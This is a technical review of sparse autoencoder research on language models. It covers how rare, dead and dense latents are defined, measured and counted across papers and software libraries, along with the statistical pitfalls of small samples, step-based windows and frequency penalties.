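Other researchers use "rare" for latents that are far more active. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, defines low density as below 0.1% for one family of autoencoders and below 0.012% for another, adjusting for dictionary size. The 0.1% limit is about a thousand times higher than Bricken's.

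### The smallest frequency a sample can show

In a sample of $N$ tokens, a latent's measured frequency can only be $0$, $1/N$, $2/N$ and so on. No latent can have a measured frequency between $0$ and $1/N$, even if many have true frequencies in that range.

The forum post *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* compares the usual sparsity penalty with a penalty on the square root of each activation, using a small language model, Pythia-70M. The square-root version had more low-frequency latents. The post sets the threshold for low frequency at $10^{-5}$, a value chosen by looking at the histograms, and measures frequency over 100,000 tokens. The threshold is therefore one activation, the lowest nonzero frequency the sample can measure. If "low-frequency" means strictly below the threshold, these latents never fired in the sample and are simply the dead latents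 under a 100,000-token window. The data can't show whether the extra latents are unable to fire or fire once in a million tokens.

Chance has a large effect on measured frequencies this close to the limit. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a latent with a true frequency of $10^{-5}$ is as likely to fire exactly once as not to fire. A latent that is ten times rarer has about a 10% chance of firing, and if it does, its measured frequency is at least ten times too high. If a latent's true frequency is below $1/N$, its measured frequency is always either zero or too high.

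The limit also distorts histograms. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from one activation to two is the same as from 1,000 to 2,000, but no latent can fall between one and two. If the bars are narrow, the left edge of the histogram breaks up into separate spikes, which a reader could mistake for a cluster. Latents that never fire can also look like a cluster when researchers give them an arbitrary place on the axis. One of Nanda's histograms has a spike at $10^{-6.5}$, close to where Bricken's cluster was, but he explains in the caption that these latents never fired.

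More data reduces these problems. If activations are independent, the relative error of a frequency estimated from $n$ activations is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 32% for 10 activations and 10% for 100. Measuring a frequency of $10^{-5}$ to within 10% therefore takes about 10 million tokens, and a frequency of $10^{-7}$ takes about a billion. Bricken's cut-off of one in a million meets this 10% standard, because it corresponds to 100 activations in a sample of 100 million tokens.

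Researchers can also set the minimum as a count. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests how well ordinary text embeddings predict each latent's activity. It drops latents with fewer than 10 activations in the test data and reports the rest in frequency bands. A minimum count guarantees some precision for every remaining latent, but the frequency it corresponds to depends on the size of the test set.

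### Why the rare latents share a direction

Bricken and colleagues believed their cluster was an artefact of training the autoencoder. Nanda was less sure, because the same encoder direction appeared with two different seeds, which suggested that the direction reflected something real about the language model.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that these latents are still dying. A latent's weights are updated only when it fires, so the less often it fires, the more slowly it changes, and it may spend a very long time between "very rare" and "dead". If training pushes many useless latents to fire as seldom as possible, they could all converge on whichever direction achieves this best. Nanda found the argument persuasive. It would also explain why a new autoencoder, whose weights he kept perpendicular to the shared direction, had its own cluster of rare latents that shared a different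 direction.

The commenter predicted that such latents would activate steadily less often, but in Nanda's run they activated more often late in training. Their frequencies began to rise above $10^{-5}$ at about 1.6 billion tokens, and by 2 billion most were between $10^{-4.5}$ and $10^{-4}$. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, but it isn't a clean test because Nanda had been resetting the rarest latents throughout.

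In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan offer a more specific explanation, which they present as preliminary. They found that the rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Other latents have similar weight on these neurons but also have weight on other neurons.

The proposed mechanism starts with a latent that never finds a useful decoder direction. Whenever it fires, training makes it fire less, so its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. The exceptions are its weights on the weakly active neurons, which each have a nearly constant, nonzero value after the autoencoder subtracts its bias vector. If the latent gives each of these neurons a weight of the opposite sign, the products add up to a nearly constant negative number. This lowers the latent's value on every token, so the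 shared direction acts as a second negative bias.

This explains most of what Nanda saw. The direction is the same across seeds because it depends on which of the language model's neurons are weakly active. The decoder directions look random because these latents never learned to add anything useful to the reconstruction. Nanda was right that the direction reflects something about the language model, but that doesn't mean the latents detect a feature. In this account, the sparsity penalty is the underlying cause because it suppresses latents before they become useful.

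### How to recognise a detector of a rare concept

A latent can also fire rarely because its concept is rare. Such a latent should differ measurably from Nanda's. Its frequency should settle near the concept's instead of drifting as training continues. Its encoder and decoder directions should roughly agree, and it shouldn't fire on the same tokens as thousands of other rare latents. It should also fire much more often in text about its concept.

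The effect of removing a rarely active latent is less informative if researchers average it over all text. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 1, which is a large effect. Removing it raises the average loss by only 0.000001, which would be very hard to detect. A fairer test would measure the loss only on the tokens where the latent fires.

Some infrequent latents have a clear, specific meaning. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports one for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the diaphragm) that was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. Its written description predicted its activity with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. Across the whole dictionary, frequency and interpretability were not correlated. However, 0.03% is about three times Nanda's cut-off and 300 times Bricken's,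 so this latent is rare only by a looser standard.

A rare concept gets a latent only if the training data contains enough examples of it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no latent for purple underparts in a set of bird photographs and attributed this to the very small number of examples. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained autoencoders on text selected for a particular subject. The latents of its physics autoencoder covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than those of an autoencoder trained on general web text, and many of these tokens were physics terms. This suggests that some rare concepts lack latents in ordinary dictionaries because the training data contains too few examples of them.

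More frequent latents aren't always easier to interpret, either. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Almost none of the latents in a high-frequency band had a clear interpretation, so the study switched to a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. That band still excludes the rarest fifth of latents, where a cluster like Bricken's would be.

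Another approach is to train the autoencoder again from a different seed and see which latents reappear. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared nine autoencoders and measured frequencies over 10 million tokens. The latents that fired most rarely had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders, while the most frequent had one in all eight. Between these extremes, however, many latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents that all nine shared. Some latents without a counterpart also had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a latent that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily an artefact.

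In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other runs had a similar decoder direction, and stable if at least 95% did. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even though the larger number more than made up for their lower frequency.

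Even so, Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable latents are "not merely failed or noisy". The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, which different runs seem to divide up differently. More training didn't get rid of the unstable latents either. Their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, when it should have kept falling if they were slowly dying. But their average frequency of 0.18% is 18 times Nanda's cut-off, so this is weak evidence about latents as rare as his.

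The result of such a test also depends on whether researchers compare encoder or decoder directions. Nanda's rare latents had the same encoder direction in both runs but scattered decoder directions. They would look highly reproducible in a test that compares encoders but would probably count as unstable in Gerasimov's, which compares decoders. Paulo and Belrose require both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

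In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction, which avoids waiting for a rare latent to fire in existing text. They gave the model only the encoder directions of 512 latents from a dictionary of about 131,000. With eight attempts per latent, it got 89% of them to fire. It failed on 6.5% even after 64 attempts, and the failures were concentrated among rare latents.

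A generated text that activates a latent proves that the latent can fire, which may be true even if it has zero recorded activations. Generated texts are less useful for working out what the latent detects, because they tend to resemble each other. Descriptions based on them correctly identified only 38% of the real passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. Failing to generate an activating text doesn't prove that a latent is dead. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues showed a language model real passages that activated the difficult latents, the model wrote new text that activated them.

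## How software libraries count dead latents

Many researchers train autoencoders with a shared software library and report the library's count of dead latents. Some libraries track how much training has passed since each latent last fired, and count the latent as dead once that amount exceeds a limit. Others run the autoencoder on a fixed sample of text and count a latent as dead if it never fires on that sample.

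Libraries that track how long it has been since each latent last fired do so during training, usually to choose which latents to revive. Tests of whether latents fire on a sample of data usually come after training and supply the figures in published tables. A library can use both methods, so the same autoencoder can have two different percentages of dead latents.

### Clocks and samples

The code that Gao and colleagues released at OpenAI stores, for each latent, the number of training steps since the latent's value was last nonzero. When this number exceeds a setting called `dead_steps_threshold`, the latent becomes eligible for AuxK, the extra loss term that revives dead latents.

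In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model, using code based partly on OpenAI's. They count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired at any layer in the last 10 million training tokens. In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, 10 million tokens give about 60 million activation vectors, so a latent has six times as many chances to fire as it would in a single-layer autoencoder with the same window. The extra chances make no difference to a latent that responds to only one layer. Lawson and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues among their precedents for the 10-million-token rule, although Bricken's training window was 102.4 million tokens.

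SAELens has settings for both a clock, which tracks how long a latent has gone without firing, and a frequency test. `dead_feature_window` sets the clock's limit, `feature_sampling_window` sets the period of training over which frequencies are measured, and `dead_feature_threshold` sets the frequency cut-off. The library's guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, doesn't list their default values and refers users to the configuration class in the code. SAELens logs the number of dead latents so that users can monitor training. Published SAELens autoencoders come with a configuration file, so readers can look up the settings behind a particular count. The library can also load their sparsity statistics.

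EleutherAI's sparsify library roughly follows Gao's recipe, according to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the project description for version 1.3.0. This suggests that sparsify counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, but the description doesn't give a rule or a value. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a page about its Language-Model-SAEs library, gives advice on preventing dead latents but no rule for counting them.

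In their published statistics for *dictionary_learning*, Marks, Karvonen and Mueller count a latent as alive if it fires on at least one of 8,192 random tokens. Their library can also reset dead latents during training, following Bricken's resampling procedure, at an interval the user sets with `resample_steps`.

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of evaluations for trained autoencoders. Chanin calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* SAEBench measures L0 on about 4.1 million tokens of web text, split into 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens. To score explanations, it samples 1,000 "non-dead" latents using a different set of 2 million tokens. If one activation makes a latent non-dead, a latent that fires on one token in a million has a 14% chance of counting as dead in the smaller set and a 1.7% chance of never firing in the larger one.

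| Software | Version or date | What the rule looks at | Window | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code | 2024 | time since last activation | set in steps; typically 10 million tokens in the paper | training | revival with AuxK |
| Multi-layer SAE code | 2024 | time since last activation | 76 steps or 10 million tokens | training | revival with AuxK |
| SAELens | documentation of April 2026 | time since last activation, and frequency | defaults not in the guide | training | log entry |
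| sparsify | 1.3.0 | not in the project description | not in the project description | – | – |
| dictionary_learning, "% alive" | README, December 2024 or later | any activation in a sample | 8,192 tokens | random tokens, after training | published statistic |
| dictionary_learning, resampling | same README | Bricken's procedure | set by the user, in steps | training | revival by reset |
| OpenMOSS Language-Model-SAEs | undated documentation | not on the SAE page | not on the SAE page | – | – |
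| SAEBench | 2025 | "non-dead", with no minimum count in the paper | 2 million tokens | text from The Pile, after training | choice of latents to score |

### The same setting at different batch sizes

A threshold set in training steps covers a different amount of text when the batch size changes. Several of the published multi-layer autoencoders have `dead_steps_threshold` set to 76. Lawson and colleagues used the same batch size as Gao's team, 131,072 tokens, so 76 steps is just under 10 million tokens. In the configuration file for Gemma 2 2B, Lawson left the step setting empty and entered 10,000,000 tokens instead.

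Copying the 76 into a run with smaller batches gives a much shorter window. The table shows the resulting window at batch sizes from other projects. The last column gives the chance that a latent firing on one token in a million will count as dead at any one check.

| Tokens per step | Where this batch size occurs | 76 steps in tokens | Steps needed for 10 million tokens | Chance of counting as dead |
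|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | SAEBench's autoencoders | 155,648 | 4,883 | 86% |
| 4,096 | the example in the SAELens guide | 311,296 | 2,441 | 73% |
| 8,192 | Bricken and colleagues | 622,592 | 1,221 | 54% |
| 16,384 | an example command for sparsify, on one GPU | 1,245,184 | 610 | 29% |
| 131,072 | Gao and colleagues; Lawson and colleagues | 9,961,472 | 76 | 0.005% |

With batches of 2,048 tokens, the revival method would therefore treat most working latents of this frequency as dead. Conversely, a setting of 4,883 steps is right for those small batches, but at Lawson's batch size it would span 640 million tokens, and a latent could be useless for most of a training run before the step counter flagged it.

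The number of tokens per step can be hard to find. Lawson's file for Gemma 2 2B has a `batch_size` of 1 because the program processes one sequence of 2,048 tokens at a time, but it updates the weights only after 64 sequences, or 131,072 tokens. If a step counter advanced with every sequence instead of every update, 76 steps would again mean 155,648 tokens.

The number of tokens per step also depends on the number of GPUs. The sparsify command in the table combines 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens before each update. If it runs on eight GPUs and each processes its own text, an update covers 131,072 tokens, and the same 76 steps cover 10 million tokens instead of 1.2 million.

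The SAELens guide describes its batch size in two incompatible ways. It defines `train_batch_size_tokens` as a number of tokens, but a later passage gives the batch size as that number times the context length. In the example, where the two values are 4,096 and 256, a step is 4,096 tokens by the definition and about a million by the later passage. The example code supports the smaller figure, because it multiplies `train_batch_size_tokens` by the number of steps to get the total training tokens. Relying on the later passage would overestimate every window by a factor of 256.

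A clock also can't flag a latent as dead until training has run for longer than the window. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated some of their autoencoders at several points, including before training began and after 5 million tokens. A 10-million-token clock would show no dead latents at either point, even though a sample test could already find some.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

The multi-layer configurations also contain a `dead_threshold` of 0.001, so a latent's activation has to reach about 0.001 to reset its inactivity counter. Under a "greater than zero" rule, an activation of 0.0004 would be enough.

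A latent whose value is always between 0 and 0.001 would have a frequency of 100% and count toward L0 on every token, but it would still be classified as dead because its clock would never restart. This should be rare under TopK, because a value that small seldom ranks among the $k$ largest. The minimum mainly stops negligible values from making a useless latent count as alive.

How negligible a latent value of 0.001 is depends on the scale of the model's activations. Lawson and colleagues rescale each activation vector to have a variance of 1, so with 512 dimensions its length is about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6. Their decoder directions have length 1, so a latent with a value of 0.001 contributes a vector about 0.004% as long as the input. The dictionary_learning library can rescale activations so that their typical length is 1, in which case the same value would contribute a vector about 0.1%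 as long as the input. A minimum of 0.001 would therefore be about 23 times stricter relative to the input's length.

The SAELens setting `dead_feature_threshold` has a similar name, but it is a cut-off on how often a latent fires. Setting it to 0.001 would classify every latent that fires on fewer than one token in 1,000 as dead. In one analysis, Lawson and colleagues also use 0.001 in this second sense, counting a latent as active at a layer only if it fires there on more than 10,000 of 10 million tokens. They caution that the result depends strongly on this choice.

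A very low frequency cut-off may count only latents that never fired. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the smallest possible nonzero frequency is $10^{-7}$, so a latent falls below a cut-off of $10^{-8}$ only if it never fired. The cut-off would make a difference only with more than 100 million tokens.

Plotting conventions can also distort the count of dead latents. The forum post *domain specific saes* changed frequencies of zero to $10^{-8}$ so that dead latents would appear on a logarithmic axis. Applying the rule "dead if below $10^{-8}$" to these values would count every dead latent as alive.

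### The GPT-2 Small autoencoders

The choice between rules caused a public disagreement in 2024, after Bloom published twelve autoencoders with about 25,000 latents each in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). These autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. Bloom reported that 83.4% of latents were alive in the layer 1 autoencoder and 100% in the layer 7 autoencoder.

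An outside researcher tested these two autoencoders with separate evaluation code and found that 54% and 95% of their latents were alive. On OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used for training, the figures were 46% and 96%. But the researcher's L0 values roughly matched Bloom's, at about 15 in layer 1 and 58 in layer 7.

Bloom replied that 8,192 tokens were far too few to estimate the share of dead latents, because many latents fire on fewer than one token in 1,000. The table gives the chance of missing a latent in a sample of that size, again treating the tokens as independent.

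| Frequency of the latent | Expected activations | Chance of counting as dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.008 | 99% |

Bloom was right about the sample, but it starts to miss latents at lower firing frequencies than the reply suggests. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 will almost certainly fire in the sample, while one that fires on one in 10,000 has nearly an even chance of being missed. An evaluator needs about 300,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of catching a latent that fires on one token in 100,000.

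These chances are large enough to explain the disagreement over layer 1. The sample has to miss 45% of the living latents for their share to appear to fall from 83.4% to 46%. It would miss almost exactly that many if every living latent fired on one token in 10,000. Their mean frequency is about seven times higher, since an L0 of 14.7 spread over some 21,000 living latents gives 0.07%. But a few latents that fire very often can raise the mean that high even if most are rare. In layer 7, where L0 is four times higher, the small sample missed only 4–5% of the latents.

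The difference in text length may also have contributed. Bloom trained and tested the autoencoders on contexts of 128 tokens, while the outside evaluation used much longer ones. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the model's layer 1 activations on these longer contexts, the prediction loss was 6.45, compared with Bloom's 3.33. The outside researcher reproduced Bloom's reconstruction results after limiting contexts to 128 tokens. If the autoencoders work badly later in a text, different latents may fire there, so a fair recount of living latents would need both more tokens and the original context length.

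The same thread turned up an error in another statistic, the share of variance explained. This compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average, $\mu$:

$$1-\frac{\sum\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum\|x-\mu\|^2}$$

Bloom had not centred the activations by subtracting $\mu$. Without this step, the denominator also includes the squared length of $\mu$, which makes the error look smaller. For example, if that squared length is nine times the variance, an autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance appears to explain 98%. Bloom accepted the correction, recalculated the figures for the two layers and got very similar results. The omission could still have a large effect on the figures for models with a large average activation.

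A separate bug affected the revival of dead latents. In Bloom's code, a latent that hadn't fired for 5,000 steps was supposed to receive "ghost gradients", an artificial training signal based on the exponential of its pre-activation. The exponential changes even when the pre-activation is negative, so the signal can reach a latent that isn't firing. But the code applied ReLU first, which turned every negative pre-activation into zero and blocked the signal.

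Bloom at first credited ghost gradients with helping to avoid dead latents. After finding the bug, Bloom attributed the low number of dead latents in later layers to using a smaller dictionary than in an earlier run, which had about 50,000 latents. The clock may have flagged the right latents throughout, but a low death rate was not evidence that ghost gradients worked.

### Reading a table of living latents

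Marks and colleagues also used the 8,192-token test for the statistics they publish on their dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-70M. Depending on the layer, 12–20% of latents are alive in the dictionaries for attention outputs, 25–44% in those for feed-forward outputs, and 22–45% in those for the residual stream.

If a latent doesn't fire in 8,192 tokens, we can be fairly confident only that it fires on fewer than one token in about 2,700. Many of Bricken's interpretable latents fired far less often than that, so this test doesn't show that 80% or more of the attention latents can never fire.

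The difference between the attention and feed-forward dictionaries is more informative. In layer 1, the attention dictionary has an L0 of 127 and the feed-forward dictionary has an L0 of 69, so the attention latents fired nearly twice as many times in total over the sample. However, only 17% of the attention latents fired at least once, compared with 44% of the feed-forward latents. Among the latents that fired, attention latents averaged about 190 firings each and feed-forward latents about 40. A small sample is therefore enough to show that the attention dictionary concentrates its activity in far fewer latents, but not whether the other latents are dead or just rarely active.

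OpenMOSS suggests that attention outputs lead to many dead latents because they vary within only about 60% of the available dimensions. Many randomly initialised latents therefore point in directions where the activations hardly vary. Evo1, the genomic model that Simon and colleagues studied, is a more extreme case. OpenMOSS recommends restricting the initial decoder directions to the dimensions in which the activations vary, starting with 384 out of 768, and reports that this greatly reduces the number of dead latents.

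The test also has a built-in ceiling when a dictionary is large. Each living latent needs at least one activation, so the number of latents that can appear alive is no greater than the total number of activations:

$$\text{share alive} \le \frac{L_0 \times 8192}{M}$$

Templeton's largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents and an L0 below 300. Even if no latent fired twice, at most 7% of them could fire within 8,192 tokens, so the library's test would have counted at least 93% as dead, compared with the published 65%.

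The ceiling also applies to the first dictionaries released with the library. Marks compares dictionaries of 8,192 and 32,768 latents in the post announcing them, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. The larger ones were trained with a sparsity penalty three times as strong, and only 12–23% of their latents were alive, which Marks took as a sign that the penalty was too strong. In layer 0, however, an average of only 2.9 latents were active per token (the L0), so no more than 72% of the larger dictionary's latents could have appeared alive in 8,192 tokens.

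The stronger penalty did have drawbacks. In layer 1, the larger dictionary recovered 77% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, compared with 92% for the smaller one. In layer 3, a smaller share of the larger dictionary's latents were alive, but it still had more living latents in total, with about 7,400 of 32,768 (23%) compared with about 4,800 of 8,192 (59%). Marks also thought the latents in the larger dictionaries seemed more interpretable, though it was hard to tell.

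Dead latents can also distort measurements of feature absorption. Absorption happens when a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers, such as a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on certain words beginning with S. The SAEBench team originally found less absorption in some autoencoders, but on the benchmark's web page, Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, they now attribute this to a high percentage of dead latents. This fits the published benchmark, where absorption generally gets worse as dictionaries grow. An autoencoder with many dead latents is effectively a smaller one, so it can score well on absorption without being better designed.

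Reviving dead latents lowers the death rate but doesn't guarantee that they become useful. Marks reset dead latents every 30,000 steps, or roughly every 240 million tokens, with the last reset at step 90,000 of 100,000. The reset latents tended to fire very often, and Marks speculated, with very low confidence, that the final 10,000 steps were too few for them to stabilize. If so, some latents that would have counted as dead had become dense instead, and they raised the figure in the "% alive" column.

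## Dense latents: artefacts or features?

Dense latents are active on a large share of all tokens, which puts them at the opposite end of the frequency histogram from dead ones. Researchers often assumed they were noise, and some changed how they train autoencoders to get rid of them. In 2025, other researchers reported that many dense latents correspond to something the language model computes.

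### The 10% cut-off

In 2024 Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents active on more than 10% of tokens as "very high frequency" and also used a wider criterion of 1%. Their histograms give some support for a cut-off near 10%. At an L0 of about 70, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had a small separate hump of very frequent latents. Gated autoencoders had no such hump but had extra latents with frequencies between 1% and 10%. The comparison between designs depended on the cut-off because only the 1% criterion includes these extra Gated latents, while both criteria include the hump.

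*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) by default counts a latent as dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens. Most of the paper's evidence comes from Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. From this set, it uses the autoencoders with about 16,000 latents trained on each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

Sun and colleagues also plotted the share of latents in each layer that fire on more than 5%, 20% and 30% of tokens. The share spikes in some of layers 0–4 at the 5% and 10% cut-offs, but not at 20% or 30%. It is stable in layers 5–23 at all four cut-offs and rises in the last two layers. The latents behind the early spikes mostly track parts of speech, and their frequencies are just above the cut-offs. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to chance differences between training runs. Small differences are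 enough because a latent that fires on 11% of tokens in one layer is counted at the 10% cut-off, while a similar one that fires on 9% in the next layer is not. Someone who saw only the 10% curve could easily conclude that the early layers represent very different numbers of dense signals.

For one analysis they raised the cut-off to 20% and compared the subspaces (sets of directions) spanned by the dense latents of different layers. They found three groups of similar layers, at the start, middle and end of the model. They chose 20% because the pattern is clearer there than at 10%, where the same groups appear but the layers within them are less alike. Their steering experiments also used the 20% cut-off, which at least one latent in each pair had to exceed.

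Sampling error matters much less for dense latents than for dead ones. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error on a frequency of 10% is 0.3 percentage points. The kind of text matters more. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, took an autoencoder trained on English web text and ran it on French Wikipedia. One latent that responded to French loan words was sparse in English but active across much of the French text.

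A percentage of dense latents also depends heavily on dictionary size. The figures that Sun and colleagues give for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, imply a little over 100 dense latents, or about 0.7% of the dictionary. The much larger dictionaries that Rajamanoharan's team trained on Gemma 2 9B had at most 78, or 0.06%. The shares differ by a factor of more than ten, but the numbers of latents may be quite similar. (The models differ too, and layer 25 is one of the two layers where dense latents become more common.)

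Chen and Batson of Anthropic (2025), in *Interpretable dense features*, instead examined the ten most frequently active features in a dictionary of 30 million, with no minimum frequency. One of the ten responds to commas, which make up roughly 5% of the tokens in ordinary English prose, so if that feature fires on little else, it wouldn't meet the 10% criterion. Conversely, taking only the top ten at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B would leave out about nine-tenths of the latents that Sun's team calls dense.

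### Training dense latents away

Rajamanoharan's team found that high-frequency latents in JumpReLU autoencoders tended to be harder to interpret than others, though less so in sparser autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to remove these latents and traced the problem to the sparsity penalty.

The training loss of a JumpReLU autoencoder adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent on each token, so the average penalty per token is $\lambda L_0$. Since $L_0$ is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies $p_i$, the average penalty equals $\lambda M\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the mean frequency of the $M$ latents. Only the mean frequency affects the penalty, so two latents that each fire on 5% of tokens add $0.1\lambda$, the same as one that fires on 9.9% and one that fires on 0.1%. TopK has the same property, because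 it fixes the total number of activations but not how they are divided among latents. Neither design discourages a latent that fires on 40% of tokens if it improves the reconstruction enough.

Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The sum of the squared frequencies is $M(\bar p^2+\mathrm{Var}(p))$, so for a given mean, the squared term penalises variance. The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term equals the ordinary penalty. They tried 10% and 1%. The table shows the average penalty per activation as a multiple of the ordinary L0 penalty.

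| Frequency of the latent | $p_0$ = 10% | $p_0$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 |
| 40% | 5 | 41 |

The penalty on rare latents is therefore almost the same as before. With only the squared term, it would be nearly zero, and Smith and colleagues note that this version would leave few latents at either end of the frequency range.

They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and, especially with $p_0$ at 10%, left the rest of the histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders. This counts against a 2024 suggestion by Rajamanoharan's team that Gated autoencoders may already do about as well as an autoencoder can without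 high-frequency latents, and that removing these latents might therefore eliminate JumpReLU's advantage over them.

It is less clear that the new dictionaries were easier to interpret. The average explanation score showed no clear pattern, although weighting each latent by how often it activates made the result look more favourable. Smith and colleagues had not tested the dictionaries on tasks such as steering. They also doubted whether removing dense latents was the right goal, because some might represent meaningful directions that nobody had interpreted yet.

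They also suspected that the penalty might just break a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. Suppose a latent that fires on 30% of tokens splits into ten latents that each fire on a different 3% of tokens. The ordinary L0 penalty stays at $0.3\lambda$. With $p_0$ at 10%, the new penalty falls from $1.2\lambda$ to $0.39\lambda$, so it strongly favours the split. The number of dense latents drops from one to zero, even though the ten latents together fire on the same tokens as the original.

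A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace the model uses all the time. One of the researchers agreed that this kind of pathology was plausible. Another argued that an ad hoc training method is acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter replied that automated explanation scores don't measure that reliably.

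Replacing the L0 penalty with L1, which penalises activations by their size, might also remove dense latents. One of the JumpReLU developers guessed this in a forum discussion, *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, but had not checked. Gated autoencoders, which use L1, lack the hump of very frequently active latents.

Despite these doubts, Google DeepMind included a frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for all its Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports that the penalty prevented high-frequency features from forming in any of the dictionaries. The absence of dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 therefore results from the training method and isn't evidence about Gemma 3.

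The same dictionaries use a Matryoshka loss, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones and so favours general latents. The forum post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* recommends this design for finding "general, high-frequency concepts like parts of speech", which feature absorption breaks up in standard autoencoders. The two parts of the training have opposite effects on a concept such as nouns, which is present on more than a tenth of tokens.

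### Removing the dense directions and retraining

If training produces dense latents regardless of the data, they should appear whichever activations an autoencoder is trained on. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK autoencoder on 1 billion tokens, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and removed that subspace from the activations. They then trained a second autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they trained a third after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

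At dictionary sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the second autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, while the control learned many. In the original autoencoders, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so insufficient training doesn't explain them either.

This is strong evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is a feature. For example, the removed directions might carry many sparse features whose overlap keeps a latent active on much of the text, and removing those directions would also eliminate the dense latent. The control matched the number of latents but not necessarily how much activation variance they explain. A control matched on variance would show whether dense latents simply follow the directions of greatest variance.

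Another of their results makes this less likely. They compared the dense latents with the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. One pair of latents consistently matched most of the first component (cosine similarity above 0.75). The other dense latents had little of their weight in the first component, or even in the first five together. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025), had described alignment with the main directions of variance as a general property of dense latents. The later paper calls that hypothesis only partly true.

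A second workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), compared autoencoders trained from different random seeds. The dense latents spanned much the same subspace each time, but the individual latents differed. Paulo and Belrose, however, had found that the most frequent latents in their autoencoder each had a counterpart in all eight others. The two findings needn't conflict, since Paulo and Belrose looked at frequent latents generally, not just those with frequencies above 10%.

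### Why they come in pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\Big[\text{sim}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \text{sim}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big]$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions. If two latents have an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.98, the product is 0.93. Two near-identical latents would also get a high score, because the product of two positive similarities is positive. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

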